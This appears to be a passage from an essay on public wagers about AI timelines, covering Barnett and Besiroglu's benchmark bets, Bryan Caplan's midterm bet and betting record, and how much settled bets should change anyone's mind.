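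| Above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Above 80% on the hardest programming problems in a test called APPS, at the first attempt | Faulty programs could pass the test |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than he had been told |
| A robot that washes and puts away dishes reliably, at nearly human speed | Still hard |
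| Tesla cars that drive themselves 100,000 miles per major mistake | Not very far, since most people drive further than that in their lives |

Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the 2026 bet at $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version, so Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose the 2030 bet and had taken it because the odds were good.

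Within months, a language model did far better on MATH than Barnett had expected. He then downloaded the problems for the first time and found many that an ordinary mathematics program could solve. Until then, he had relied on other people's descriptions of how hard the problems were. He also learned that the previous record, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, an old and fairly small model, so some of the apparent leap came from trying a bigger one. He cut his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030.

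Barnett conceded both bets on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and almost three years before the first deadline. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. In March nobody had yet shown that AI had met two of the milestones. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, for instance, but the terms required more than 80% on each of the test's 57 subjects. Barnett said that if he still won, it would probably be on a technicality. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if events unexpectedly turned out in the losers' favour.

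AI systems have since passed the written tests. About three years after the offer, the dishwasher and the self-driving car still stood.

Readers had complained from the start that the list was a bad stand-in for dangerous AI. One pointed out that an AI might become dictator of every country on Earth and still be unable to wash dishes. Barnett had the opposite concern, that AI could do well on a few tests and still be very far from reshaping the economy, because AI had been beating tests since 2012 and each time researchers had invented a harder one. On either account, the side that won the bet could still be wrong about the underlying dispute.

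He later said his median date for AGI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if AGI meant a program that scored very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant something that radically transformed human life. A reader argued that because he had lost the bet, he should accept the original post's dates of 2025 to 2029. He refused, saying that regulation, war or other setbacks could delay the effects of even very impressive software.

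The bet can explain only part of Barnett's move of more than twenty years. *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022), written three months before he conceded, lists his reasons. He had used ChatGPT and found that it reasoned better than he had thought possible. He had built a forecasting model whose median was 2037, he had come to expect much larger training budgets, and nearly everyone else was moving their dates earlier. He also reduced the delay he expected from regulation from 20 years to between 3 and 10.

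He defined transformation there as a year in which world output grows by more than 30% from its previous peak, or something equally significant. He used the same threshold in his later bets with Sanders and Caplan, this time betting that growth would exceed it. He could bet against rapid progress on tests and for explosive growth by 2043 without contradicting himself, because the bets involve different claims and dates.

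How much the result should change an onlooker's mind depends on how likely it was under the long-timelines view. Suppose the short-timelines view gave two or more milestones a 95% chance by 2026. If the long-timelines view gave them 40%, the result should raise an undecided onlooker's confidence in short timelines from 50% to 70%. But if someone with long timelines who had extrapolated the trends carefully would have given them 80%, it should rise only to 54%. Barnett's retrospective supports the 80% figure. He was surprised that more people hadn't bet against him, since anyone familiar with the tests could have seen that his forecasts were poor.

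### A professor's exams

Caplan's chances of winning fell even faster. ChatGPT had got a D on his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics, and he thought enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. He estimated in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He bet Barnett that by 30 January 2029 no AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Barnett says in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that an A− counts.

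Three months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had done badly on. It scored 73 out of 100, an A and the equivalent of fourth place in the class, as Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He at first suspected that the model had learned the answers from his blog, so he gave it an exam for a new course, with no earlier versions it could have seen. GPT-4 got the highest score, and Caplan called it "the real deal" in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. In February 2025, traders gave him a 7% chance of winning, on a page that also carries Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

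He changed his mind about AI's abilities, but much less about its effect on the economy, as his later bet against Karnofsky shows. The two positions are compatible, but GPT-4's success weakens his argument from base rates, because someone who relied on the same 95% would have bet against GPT-4 too.

### Twenty wins and no losses

Before his bet with Barnett, Caplan had the most impressive public betting record of any academic. He had won 24 bets in a row, several on the economy.

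In 2009, US unemployment rose above Europe's for the first time in decades, and some people thought this vindicated European labour laws. Caplan disagreed, and the Australian economist John Quiggin bet $100 against him. *This betting victory brings my record to 19 wins, 0 losses* (2019) records that Caplan would win if unemployment in fifteen EU countries averaged at least 1.5 percentage points higher than in the United States from 2009 to 2018.

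Quiggin and Caplan haggled mainly over who counts as unemployed. Quiggin (2009), in *Betting with Bryan Caplan*, wanted to include prisoners, which by his estimate would add 1.5 points to the American rate and only 0.2 to the European one. They dropped the prisoners and widened the required gap. Quiggin (2012), in *My bet with Bryan Caplan*, wrote that he had been ahead until then because the two rates were very close in 2009 and 2010. The gap had by then only just reached 1.5 points. It widened during the euro debt crisis and averaged roughly 2.7 points over the decade, so Caplan won comfortably. He would have lost a bet that ended after two years. The crisis also makes the result weak evidence about labour laws, the subject of the dispute.

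Cowen lost another bet to Caplan in early 2016, when US unemployment fell below 5%. One reader of Caplan (2016) observed that Cowen had accepted odds at which he needed only about a 9% chance of being right to break even. Someone who correctly gives an event a 12% chance and takes such odds will lose about seven times out of eight, so one loss hardly shows that he misjudged it.

Caplan's narrowest win was on the European Union, which Britain left a month after the bet's deadline. If Britain had left before the deadline, he would have lost on a technicality, because the bet began as an argument about whether the EU was close to collapse, and it plainly wasn't.

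According to Econlib, the odds against calling twenty coin tosses in a row are more than a million to one, and most of Caplan's bets were close enough to even for his 20–0 record to be extraordinary. The record is less impressive if the bets were easier to win than coin tosses. Someone with a 90% chance of winning each bet has a 12% chance of winning twenty in a row (0.9²⁰), and at 95% the chance is 36%. The first bet on the list Caplan (2016) published was $200 to $1 that Ron Paul would not become president.

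Caplan's record does show that he is good at finding people who will accept even money on unlikely events. A reader of his *I Win My EU Bet* (2020) noticed that he usually bets on things staying as they are. This works well because most predicted upheavals don't happen, but it would also work well until the year one did. His record is therefore much better evidence about the average alarming forecast than about AI.

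The record also covers only bets that someone accepted, and Metaculus lists wagers he has offered that are missing from his public inventory. It mixes subjects too, and a reader quoted by Econlib (2017) thought that fourteen wins on one subject would be far more impressive than one win on each of fourteen subjects.

### Why the sceptics lose first

Barnett, Besiroglu and Caplan all bet against AI's abilities, and within a year all three looked likely to lose. Several of the large bets on the economy will stay open into the 2030s or 2040s. Remmelt and Abramovitch's bet on an AI crash is much closer to being settled, but it depends on company revenues rather than the wider economy.

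Some of this contrast comes from the way such bets are written. A bet that something will happen by a certain date can end early only if it happens. For example, sceptics might bet against AI passing each of ten tests within ten years. If AI passes five of the tests in the third year and never passes the others, then after three years the sceptics will have lost five bets and won none, though they will eventually win half. Anyone who counts only the settled bets at that point will underrate the sceptics.

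That excuse doesn't apply to the 2022 bet, because its first deadline has passed and AI beat the tests before then. A bet that AI will fail a test can also be lost quickly, because a new model can pass the test on the day of its release, whereas GDP takes much longer to respond.

Moll's bet could still favour him despite the sceptics' losses on tests. Suppose an onlooker gave very capable AI a 30% chance of arriving in time and, if it did, a 10% chance of causing a 15% year. Her overall estimate would be 3%. If the test results persuaded her that such AI was 90% likely to arrive in time, her estimate would rise to 9%, still less than half of what MacAskill needs to break even. Economists such as those in Karger and colleagues' survey mostly dispute how likely such AI is to cause a 15% year, and exam scores give little evidence about that.

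### Do losers change their minds?

The evidence on whether settled bets change minds is a handful of anecdotes, most of them famous because the loser was stubborn. Ehrlich said in a 2011 interview, two decades after losing his bet and paying, that people were on course to destroy their life support systems and that society would collapse. Meadows describes a similar case in which the sceptic lost. In 1990 the climate scientist James Hansen bet $100 that 1990, 1991 or 1992 would be the warmest year on record by three separate measures, and he won within six months. The sceptic, Hugh Ellsaesser, said Hansen had "lucked out" and that his own opinion had not changed. Meadows concluded that neither bet had changed any minds.

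Ellsaesser had a point, since one warm year is weak evidence of a trend. But Hansen's test required the same year to set a record on land, at sea and in the lower atmosphere. Someone who saw no warming trend should have considered that unlikely, and so should have become at least a little less confident in that view when it happened.

Simon took losing better than Ehrlich did. In 1996 he bet $1,000 that the real price of timber would fall over five years, and he paid up the next year because he no longer expected to win. Barnett and Caplan also admitted surprise long before their deadlines. Both could examine the evidence themselves, since Barnett read the problems in MATH and Caplan knew how hard his own exams were. Ehrlich already considered the measure in his bet second best when he accepted it, so he had an excuse ready when he lost.

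A reader of Quiggin's *Bet with Bryan Caplan* (2009) predicted that the loser of that kind of bet might admit to having lost but never to having been wrong. Sometimes that is the correct response. Pinker, for example, expected to win his bet with Rees even though he thought Rees was probably right about where COVID-19 came from.

Bettors could make excuses harder by publishing, along with their terms, how likely they think the broader claim is now and how likely they would think it was after losing. Someone in MacAskill's position might write that he gives AI-driven explosive growth by 2045 a 60% chance, and would lower that to 45% if Moll won in 2034. If he wrote 59% instead of 45%, readers would know in advance that a win for Moll would settle little of their disagreement.
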